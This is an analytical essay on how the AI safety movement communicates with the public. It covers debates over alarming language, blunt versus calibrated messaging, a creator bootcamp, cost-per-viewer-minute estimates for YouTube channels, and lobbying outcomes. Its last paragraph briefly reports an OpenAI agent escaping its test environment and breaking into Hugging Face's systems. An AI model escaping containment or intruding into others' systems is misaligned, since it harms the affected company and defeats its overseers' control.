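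The most serious fear is that alarming language will lead someone to commit violence. The usual example is John Sherman, a video producer who runs the AI Risk Network. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit, hired him to reach ordinary people through podcasts, emotional video advertisements and influencers, according to its *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*. A little over two weeks later, CAIS parted ways with him after podcast clips surfaced in which he described burning down AI labs as the "proper reaction" to the companies' race. Sherman told Transformer that he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut AI development down.

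A commenter on *dirk's quick takes* (2025) argued that such remarks are dangerous even if they are not literally instructions, because an extremist may take them as permission. This is plausible, but the Sherman episode is evidence only that an employer found the language unacceptable. The Center for AI Safety continued its public outreach and later made Rochelle Nadhiri, a former Meta and Robinhood executive, its head of public engagement.

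Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas outside OpenAI's headquarters. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reported that the man had written online about existential risk and had posted 34 messages over a couple of years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence.

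The case had not yet gone to trial that summer. In June, police were looking for a young woman they thought might be an accomplice, according to Maxwell (2026) in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*. She had phoned the suspect's hotel to ask for a late checkout. In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and details about the accused man's mental health emerged in court, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

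Even if he is guilty and believed everything he wrote, this would not show that outreach causes violence. Many people have read the same arguments without attacking anyone, and someone already drawn to violence may go looking for a cause. Celia Ford, who covered the attack for Transformer, points out that decades of dire climate warnings have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. Organised politics may even give angry people an alternative to violence.

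The comparison is reassuring but not conclusive. Some AI campaigners say that a handful of named people may kill everyone within a few years, which gives a would-be attacker a more obvious target and less time to act than climate change does. Either way, talk of burning down labs has little benefit and might do terrible harm.

### Saying it bluntly, and saying it again

People who agree that the field should speak in public still disagree about what it should say. One EA Forum commenter had received nine AI safety emails in a week, averaging 2,699 words, and one strongly recommended a six-hour podcast. The commenter praised the content but thought almost nobody outside the field would read it. The commenter also wrote that when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the community should have united in repeating the book's message, but instead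 added caveats until the public concluded that the matter was complicated and probably less worrying than it had seemed. On this view, the public should feel the danger first, and the nuance can come later.

Gabriel Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, also argues for speaking plainly about extinction, but for a different reason. Alfour designed the plan that ControlAI, the British campaign group, uses to lobby legislators. He thinks most policymakers and ordinary people have never heard of superintelligence or the risk of extinction, while think tanks act as if the hard part were persuasion and so worry about looking respectable.

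A three-person ControlAI team persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from several parties to publicly back AI safety measures. Segerie reports that in Canada, one ControlAI employee formed a cross-party group of MPs and triggered parliamentary hearings on superintelligence. These successes are better evidence for bluntness in private meetings, where legislators can ask questions, than for blunt slogans.

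Stating an alarming belief plainly is different from leaving out doubts to alarm people. Many researchers think extinction is possible but far from certain, so if they joined others in saying "everyone dies", they would be saying something they don't believe. Critics would notice if researchers added the caveats only after the public was frightened.

Advocates can, however, repeat a message without exaggerating it. Segerie wants officials to hear the same concern from several groups, and thinks advocates should practise message discipline, where many speakers keep to an agreed message or demand. His model is the International Campaign for the Abolition of Nuclear Weapons, which got hundreds of organisations to call for a ban and won a Nobel Peace Prize. He notes that over 200 submissions to the United Nations consultation already called for "red lines". Groups could agree on a demand like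 this while giving different odds of disaster.

### Calibration, and the line between tact and concealment

Calibrated communicators claim only as much confidence as the evidence supports, and choose their points to suit the listener. Max Winga advises forum readers to act as non-partisan experts and win over influencers of many political persuasions, since few readers have a public following. *Messages, frames and messengers*, by a communications professional with a background in climate work, proposes a more systematic approach, which is to divide the public into groups with different values, as some climate campaigns do, and find messages and messengers to suit each.

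Segerie's meetings show why calibration is useful in practice. Officials kept asking him whether Mythos was just hype. He would admit that Anthropic is good at marketing and that some of the claims were inflated, then explain that the underlying trend was real. A speaker who had promised to repeat the most frightening line would have found it harder to make those admissions.

But adapting a message to its audience can turn into hiding the real concern. Segerie says that almost all the think tanks whose members discuss existential risk freely with him are vague about it in public. His own organisation, CeSIA, was persuaded to remove the page about risks from its website, which he now considers an error. Around ten civil society organisations wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk, not even cyberattacks, although most of them had signed a public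 call for red lines on AI. They wanted to start a conversation with officials and feared that officials would stop reading if they met a risk they didn't believe in. CeSIA hesitated for two weeks, then declined to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks.

Segerie concedes that the joint text is a defensible bet about a particular audience. He has felt the pressure too, since CeSIA gets invited to diplomatic meetings partly because it looks like a serious technical organisation and not a campaign. He suggests that different groups play different roles, and that an organisation unwilling to name the risks itself can invite researchers who will. He accepts that an advocate may leave extinction out of a first meeting if the proposal makes sense without it. His better argument against doing so routinely is that officials who adopt a rule without knowing its purpose cannot defend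 it when it becomes inconvenient.

### Starting from jobs, children or data centres

Sherman would begin with what people already dislike about AI. He told Transformer that his main concern is existential risk but that campaigners have to "take side roads" to reach it, by allying with parents and people who live near proposed data centres. McCoy agrees, and regards lost jobs and surveillance as symptoms of a few unaccountable companies gathering enormous power.

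*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, by a technology founder new to the field, is the fullest defence of this approach. It cites a British trial in which extinction raised readers' willingness to act less than any other AI harm did. It also contrasts PauseAI's largest protest, which drew around 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The contrast is a little unfair, since signing a petition takes much less effort than going to a march, though the petition did achieve its aim.

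The founder responds to the fear of bad demands by proposing that the public make an issue impossible to ignore and experts write the rules. The main precedent is the case of Molly Russell, a British girl whose father campaigned against harmful content on Instagram after her death. The Online Safety Act that followed covered far more than the original harm, and the government later extended it to chatbots. But the Act expanded from one kind of online harm to others, while the coalition view requires a larger step, from objections to a noisy data centre to concern about the loss of human control. Stopping construction in one town may also only move it to another.

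Building coalitions also raises questions of honesty. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* argues that when AI safety people correct exaggerated worries about data centres, they sound condescending and lose more than they gain. That may be true, but an advocate who leaves allies' false beliefs uncorrected is relying on their mistake. Appealing across party lines raises a similar problem. A reader of Transformer warned against making AI safety another left-wing cause and recommended framing it for the populist right as well. *The current AI strategic landscape* also warns of a split between left and right, but expresses "zero interest" in feigning conservative views to prevent it.

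### A bootcamp with almost no script

In July 2026, nearly 60 content creators moved into Lighthaven, a conference centre in Berkeley, for a month-long bootcamp called Plz Don't Kill Us, which Ford described in a Transformer article of the same name. MIRI, an organisation known for bluntness, paid part of the cost, but the bootcamp had hardly any message discipline. Fellows lived there free and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds by midnight every day or leave. The video could be about anything, provided it wasn't needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed".

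The organisers explicitly told fellows that they did not have to mention AI. They wanted creators to build trust with their own audiences, and hoped some would come to care about AI risk and speak about it sincerely. They also hoped to have well-known friends to call on in an emergency. Avalon Warren, who had over 1.3 million followers and mostly posted about fashion and make-up, made a video about a security breach involving OpenAI. Most fellows did not go viral, and the most-watched video was a joke about a friend who texts her ex-boyfriend.

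One of the biggest successes in AI communication went against the coalition strategy. Avisha NessAiver, a science communicator, made a TikTok debunking misinformation about how much water data centres use, the kind of correction that some movement-builders advise against. The video drew more than 6 million views, so a correction can find an audience, but the view count doesn't show whether it won over potential allies or annoyed them.

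The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called the movement behind the bootcamp a "lifestyle grift" funded by "unaccountable dark money", even though his own firm had just run an eight-week course for content creators. When Ford asked fellows and organisers about the charge of astroturfing, most shrugged, and one fellow agreed that the bootcamp fitted the technical definition. The programme let creators choose their own subjects, but critics still objected to who funded it, as Leicht had predicted. Openly naming the funder would at least make it harder to call the money secret.

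The loose rules did not lead to much disagreement about AI either. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said he would encourage fellows to argue against taking existential risk seriously if that was their view. Ford watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that made that argument. She also saw posters made at the bootcamp, including one that read "EVEN THE CEOs WILL DIE", at a protest that month.

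Ford was not counting systematically, and Transformer's publisher runs a training programme of its own. But the pattern is plausible and has several possible explanations. The fellows may have found the arguments convincing. They may also have been sympathetic from the start, since Fernandez and his co-founder Aella chose almost all of the fellows, and nearly every fellow Ford asked had applied because of Aella. Fernandez worried that people who thought the organisers were cool would want to agree with them. Leicht fears that a popular movement will stop talking about extinction, but these fellows talked about it without being told to. However, they had spent a month living with people who advocate that concern, and most of the public will not encounter the subject that way.

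## What is known about the effect of journalism and video

Creators usually report their results in views, which platforms count automatically. But a view shows only that someone started watching. Communications work can reach people, help them understand AI risk, change what they believe about it, or lead them to act, for example by changing career or supporting a law. Most of the published evidence is about reach. There is some about belief and action, all of it rough, and almost none about understanding.

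### The price of a viewer minute

The most ambitious attempt to compare AI safety videos is *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (2025), by Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen. They wanted to start a "GiveWell for AI safety", after the charity evaluator that publishes estimates of what donations achieve. Both had a stake in the subject. Abramovitch awards grants through Manifund, and Chen, in an introduction for Manifund's newsletter, wrote that AI safety videos were among Manifund's most popular projects and that it might run a fellowship for creators.

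Their unit is the quality-adjusted viewer minute (QAVM). A viewer minute is one minute of a video watched by one person, and the formula multiplies viewer minutes by three weights:

QAVM = views × length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

Dividing the result by the cost gives QAVM per dollar.

The first three terms are about reach. Some creators sent their own viewing data. For the rest, Abramovitch took view counts and video lengths from YouTube and assumed that people watch 33% of a video on average, so a nine-minute video with 100,000 views counts as about 300,000 viewer minutes.

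The three weights are judgements:

- **Audience** is 1 for a random person anywhere in the world and higher for people with more influence or talent. Abramovitch expected most values to fall between 1 and 10, but suggested a billion for an audience consisting only of the US president.
- **Fidelity** is how much a minute of the video is worth compared with a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years.
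- **Alignment** runs from −1 to 1 and reflects how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to spread. An evaluator who mainly wants viewers to change career, and thinks a call to pause AI is half as good, would give the call 0.5.

Costs include the creators' unpaid time, and Abramovitch subtracted any income from advertising and sponsors.

The estimate for Miles was 31.6 million viewer minutes at a cost of $1 million, or 31.6 minutes per dollar. His audience weight was 12, and his fidelity weight was 1 by definition. His total weight was also 12, so his alignment weight must have been 1. Multiplying 31.6 by 12 gives about 379 QAVM per dollar. The increase comes entirely from the audience weight, which is a judgement about who watches.

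Abramovitch based that judgement on conversations with about 50 people, most of whom he met at Mox or a social event in San Francisco. He asked which AI safety YouTubers they watched, and everyone named Miles first. Three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. This is evidence that the videos led people to act, and three careers might well justify $1 million. But he asked people who were already in these social circles, so he would have missed viewers who watched and did nothing. Miles also started earlier than the other channels, so he had more time to influence people who now work in the field.

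Abramovitch and Chen concluded that good channels produce 150 to 300 QAVM per dollar. They compared this with paying YouTube to promote an existing video, which costs about three cents for a 15-second view, or about 8 viewer minutes per dollar. This gives the channels an apparent advantage of roughly 20 to 40 times, but it compares weighted minutes with raw ones. In raw minutes per dollar, Miles's channel is about four times better than advertising.

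They did adjust one advertising figure, the one for a 30-second Super Bowl advertisement. It costs about $8 million and reaches 120 million people, which also comes to about 8 raw minutes per dollar, or 24 after an audience weight of 3 for mostly American viewers. People who see a promoted video should probably get a lower weight than people who chose to watch it, so Miles's true advantage may be more than fourfold, but nobody has measured the weights needed to say how much more. The advertising figures also exclude the cost of making the video.

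### How far the estimates move

Miles replied that the estimate had too few minutes and too much money. His channel's own statistics showed 46.4 million viewer minutes. His AI videos for Computerphile, a computer science channel, added an estimated 97.3 million, and he thought his grants came to only about $300,000. Chen answered that the $1 million was meant to cover the years when Miles funded himself. The effect of these choices is large:

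| Viewer minutes counted | Cost | Raw minutes per dollar | QAVM per dollar, at a weight of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31.6 million (first estimate) | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| 46.4 million (Miles's channel data) | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| 143.7 million (with Computerphile) | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

Even if the weight of 12 is accepted, the highest figure is about fifteen times the lowest. The highest figure is probably an overestimate, because it excludes Miles's unpaid time and whatever Computerphile spent.

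Michaël Trazzi, the creator who organised the Stop the AI Race protest, made a similar complaint about his TikTok clips. He said that Abramovitch and Chen had understated his viewer minutes by a factor of ten and put his costs at $24,000, when he had done only four weeks of funded work, worth $8,000. With his numbers, the clips scored 389 per dollar instead of 18.

Abramovitch generally accepted corrections to the data, but he rejected this one to the costs. He thought they should rise to $26,000, because Trazzi had been posting for 13 weeks and had asked for $2,000 a week. Abramovitch argued that if unpaid weeks counted as free, creators could improve their scores by not paying themselves. This seems right, especially for someone choosing a career, whose main investment is their own time.

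Trazzi called the figures of 389 and 18 quality-adjusted, but he later described the 18 as plain viewer minutes per dollar. He also gave a fuller count of 4.15 million minutes, which at a cost of $26,000 comes to 160 raw minutes per dollar. That is 16 quality-adjusted viewer minutes per dollar with the original total weight of 0.1, or about 160 with Trazzi's own weight of about 1. So even when both sides agree on the minutes and the cost, the clips could be among the least cost-effective items on the list or among the better ones, depending on the weight. Trazzi first rated the clips' fidelity at 0.9, but halved it after the researcher Neel Nanda objected that people on TikTok are mostly scrolling idly.

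The formula also gives a viewer's hundredth minute the same value as the first. Jeff Kaufman, a commenter, would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour, even though the hour-long video produces more viewer minutes. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, re-ranked the channels by views per dollar, and Trazzi's TikTok account came first with 217, while Miles's channel got 7.

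Abramovitch asked in reply when anyone had ever acted because of a video under a minute long. Drew Spartz of the Species channel added that advertisers and sponsors pay 10 to 100 times less for a short-form view, which suggests that short clips have little influence on what people do. Those prices are useful evidence about selling products, but a clip that gives someone their first idea of AI risk could still be worth making. A formula that values every minute equally can't show whether it is.

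Abramovitch acknowledged that he had measured average cost-effectiveness, whereas donors should care about what the next dollar would achieve. The average is even less useful to a would-be creator, because the list consists of channels that people had heard of. As one commenter pointed out, an estimate for this kind of work as a whole would have to include the projects that collapsed or never found an audience. Trazzi's impression is that people who watch AI safety videos tend to subscribe to all the channels. If so, another channel on the same topics would add less than the existing ones did.

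Martin Percy, who makes interactive films, raised the most basic objection. He wrote that YouTube has no data on whether viewers understood a video or changed their minds, so the calculation measures only the cost per view. Another commenter compared QAVM to counting the bednets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents.

Percy asks people in his AI workshops the same question at the start and the end. The share who think the AI revolution will matter as much as the evolution of humans rises from about 10% to about 40%. This measures belief more than understanding, and people may give the answer they think is expected. Percy also made an interactive film that teaches CPR. He reports that when researchers tested learners six months later, those who had used the film did 29% better than those taught face to face. That result properly measures learning, and there is no similar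 test of AI safety videos.

### Large audiences and what they did next

80,000 Hours, a careers organisation within effective altruism, started the video channel AI in Context in 2025. Its team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views for the first long video, about a scenario called AI 2027. The video got 8.9 million views and about 1.4 million watch hours, according to Chana Messinger's *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (2025). The second, about the chatbot Grok calling itself MechaHitler, got 2.7 million views and 419,000 watch hours. The videos cost about $160,000 and $174,000 respectively, including staff time.

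That is about 525 raw viewer minutes per dollar for the first video and 144 for the second, both far more than the 8 minutes that a dollar of advertising buys. This comparison uses no weights, and it is much stronger evidence about reach than the QAVM ranking.

It is less encouraging for a beginner, because 80,000 Hours promoted the first video in a newsletter sent to 500,000 people, and the team included a professional film-maker and a presenter who used to act. Messinger thinks the subject also helped, since a BBC World Service video about AI 2027 was an outlier too. The second video cost slightly more and drew less than a third of the watch time, though it was a great success by the team's original standards.

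Messinger acknowledges that the team lacks good data on who watches or whether they behave differently afterwards. The videos brought in about 197,000 and 50,000 new subscribers, but Messinger gives no figures for career changes, the outcome one would most want from a careers organisation. The team guesses that an hour of watching is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website. At 11 cents per watch hour, the equivalent of one reading hour therefore costs between 33 cents and $33. Messinger says that even $33 compares well with other programmes that 80,000 Hours thinks worthwhile. The team also wanted viewers to do something with what they had learned but was not sure what, which is the problem Ngo warned about.

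ControlAI asks viewers to contact their legislators. The videos on its own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and early 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. One paid collaboration with an established creator got 1.6 million, and an episode of Hank Green's SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Paying someone who already has an audience is probably the faster way for an organisation to reach one. Without the sponsorship prices, it is impossible to tell whether these views were cheap.

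Trazzi reports that a Siliconversations video showing people how to email their representatives led to about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. ControlAI's collaboration with Rational Animations, a much larger channel, drew about 1.4 million views but fewer emails. Trazzi thinks Siliconversations prompted more emails because emailing was the entire point of its video. If this account is right, a ranking by viewer minutes would favour the Rational Animations video even though it led to fewer emails.

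Andrea Miotti (2026) reports in *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* that by January 2026 more than 30,000 people had used ControlAI's tools to send over 160,000 messages to British and American lawmakers. These included more than 10,000 emails from ControlAI's subscribers in Britain. In *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, lgonza estimates that those emails directly led 5 to 10 parliamentarians to sign ControlAI's statement about superintelligence, which is at least 1,000 emails per signature.

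Meetings did far better than emails. By May 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed, most after direct outreach, and about half of the previously uncommitted politicians ControlAI met later signed. lgonza belongs to a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft, but the result matches Segerie's experience in France. Emails may still help in ways not counted here, for instance by making a politician more willing to take a meeting.

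Collecting signatures is also not the same as passing a law. In March 2026 a cross-party group of MPs proposed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not considered it when lgonza wrote.

### Whether people change their minds

The Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about extinction risks mainly through newspapers and magazines, has tried to measure belief directly by surveying people who had read or watched its material. Its founder, commenting on the QAVM estimate, reported that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and did not change back. The group multiplies this rate by the size of its audiences to estimate that it has persuaded about 1.8 million people.

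The 22% figure is more informative than a view count. The 1.8 million estimate is much less reliable because it is based mostly on circulation figures, which the founder admits may be too high. Someone who buys the newspaper may never turn to the article, whereas survey participants were asked to pay attention to it.

Political scientists often find much smaller effects. Segerie cites canvassing research by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which conversations shifted people's attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 53rd. The two results use different measures, and people may change their minds more easily about AI, which many have barely considered, than about subjects they already have firm opinions on. Still, if a conversation moves people this little, expecting one video to convert a fifth of its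 viewers is probably too optimistic.

Extinction may be an especially hard subject. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the public ranks existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and harm to human relationships. This fits the British trial, in which extinction increased readers' willingness to act less than other AI harms did. But someone can rank extinction last and still want the government to prevent it. A low ranking after years of outreach also doesn't show what the ranking would have been without that outreach.

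### What followed two news stories

Journalism's effect is harder to measure with numbers, because an article can matter a great deal if the right twenty people read it. The Tarbell employee relied on examples instead.

Vox's investigation of OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements is the better example. OpenAI quickly changed the terms, which were embarrassing once they were public, and this is good evidence that the reporting led to the change. Another outlet might have broken the story later, and the former employees who were willing to talk deserve part of the credit. It is also unclear how much the change reduced the risk from AI, though it is harder for a company to hide problems when former staff can speak freely.

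The claim that Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay helped to bring about Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, at first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, is much weaker. The essay cannot have caused the decision to create the taskforce, because it came out in mid-April 2023, after the government had announced the taskforce in March. Longreads' *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023) recommended the essay on 14 April. The March announcement was part of a review of foreign and defence policy, according to the UK government's press release *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, which insideHPC's *UK Announces £100M for AI Foundation Model Taskforce* (2023) carried in April.

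The essay might have influenced what the taskforce became. The April press release emphasized British AI capabilities and the use of AI in public services, with safety as one aim among several. The government then made Hogarth the chair, and the taskforce came to focus on the dangers of frontier models. Perhaps the essay got him the job, but he was a plausible candidate anyway. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* introduced him as a technology investor who had co-written an annual report on AI since 2018.

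Other people were also influencing the government. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic met the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in Downing Street (Perrigo 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). In The Spectator's *Mind games*, a former Downing Street adviser traced the government's concern to private conversations with AI researchers, some of whom were frightened by what they were building. Both accounts support the quiet strategy of persuading insiders at least as well as they support journalism. Tarbell's employee also noted that the essay was among the Financial Times's most-read articles of the year, but that is evidence of its reach rather than its effect on the government.

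Both examples come from someone recruiting for AI journalism, who naturally chose stories that seemed to have worked. Many stories have no visible effect, and even important ones can go largely unread. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, told Fortune (2026) that she could not believe how far she had to scroll through her news to find the story.
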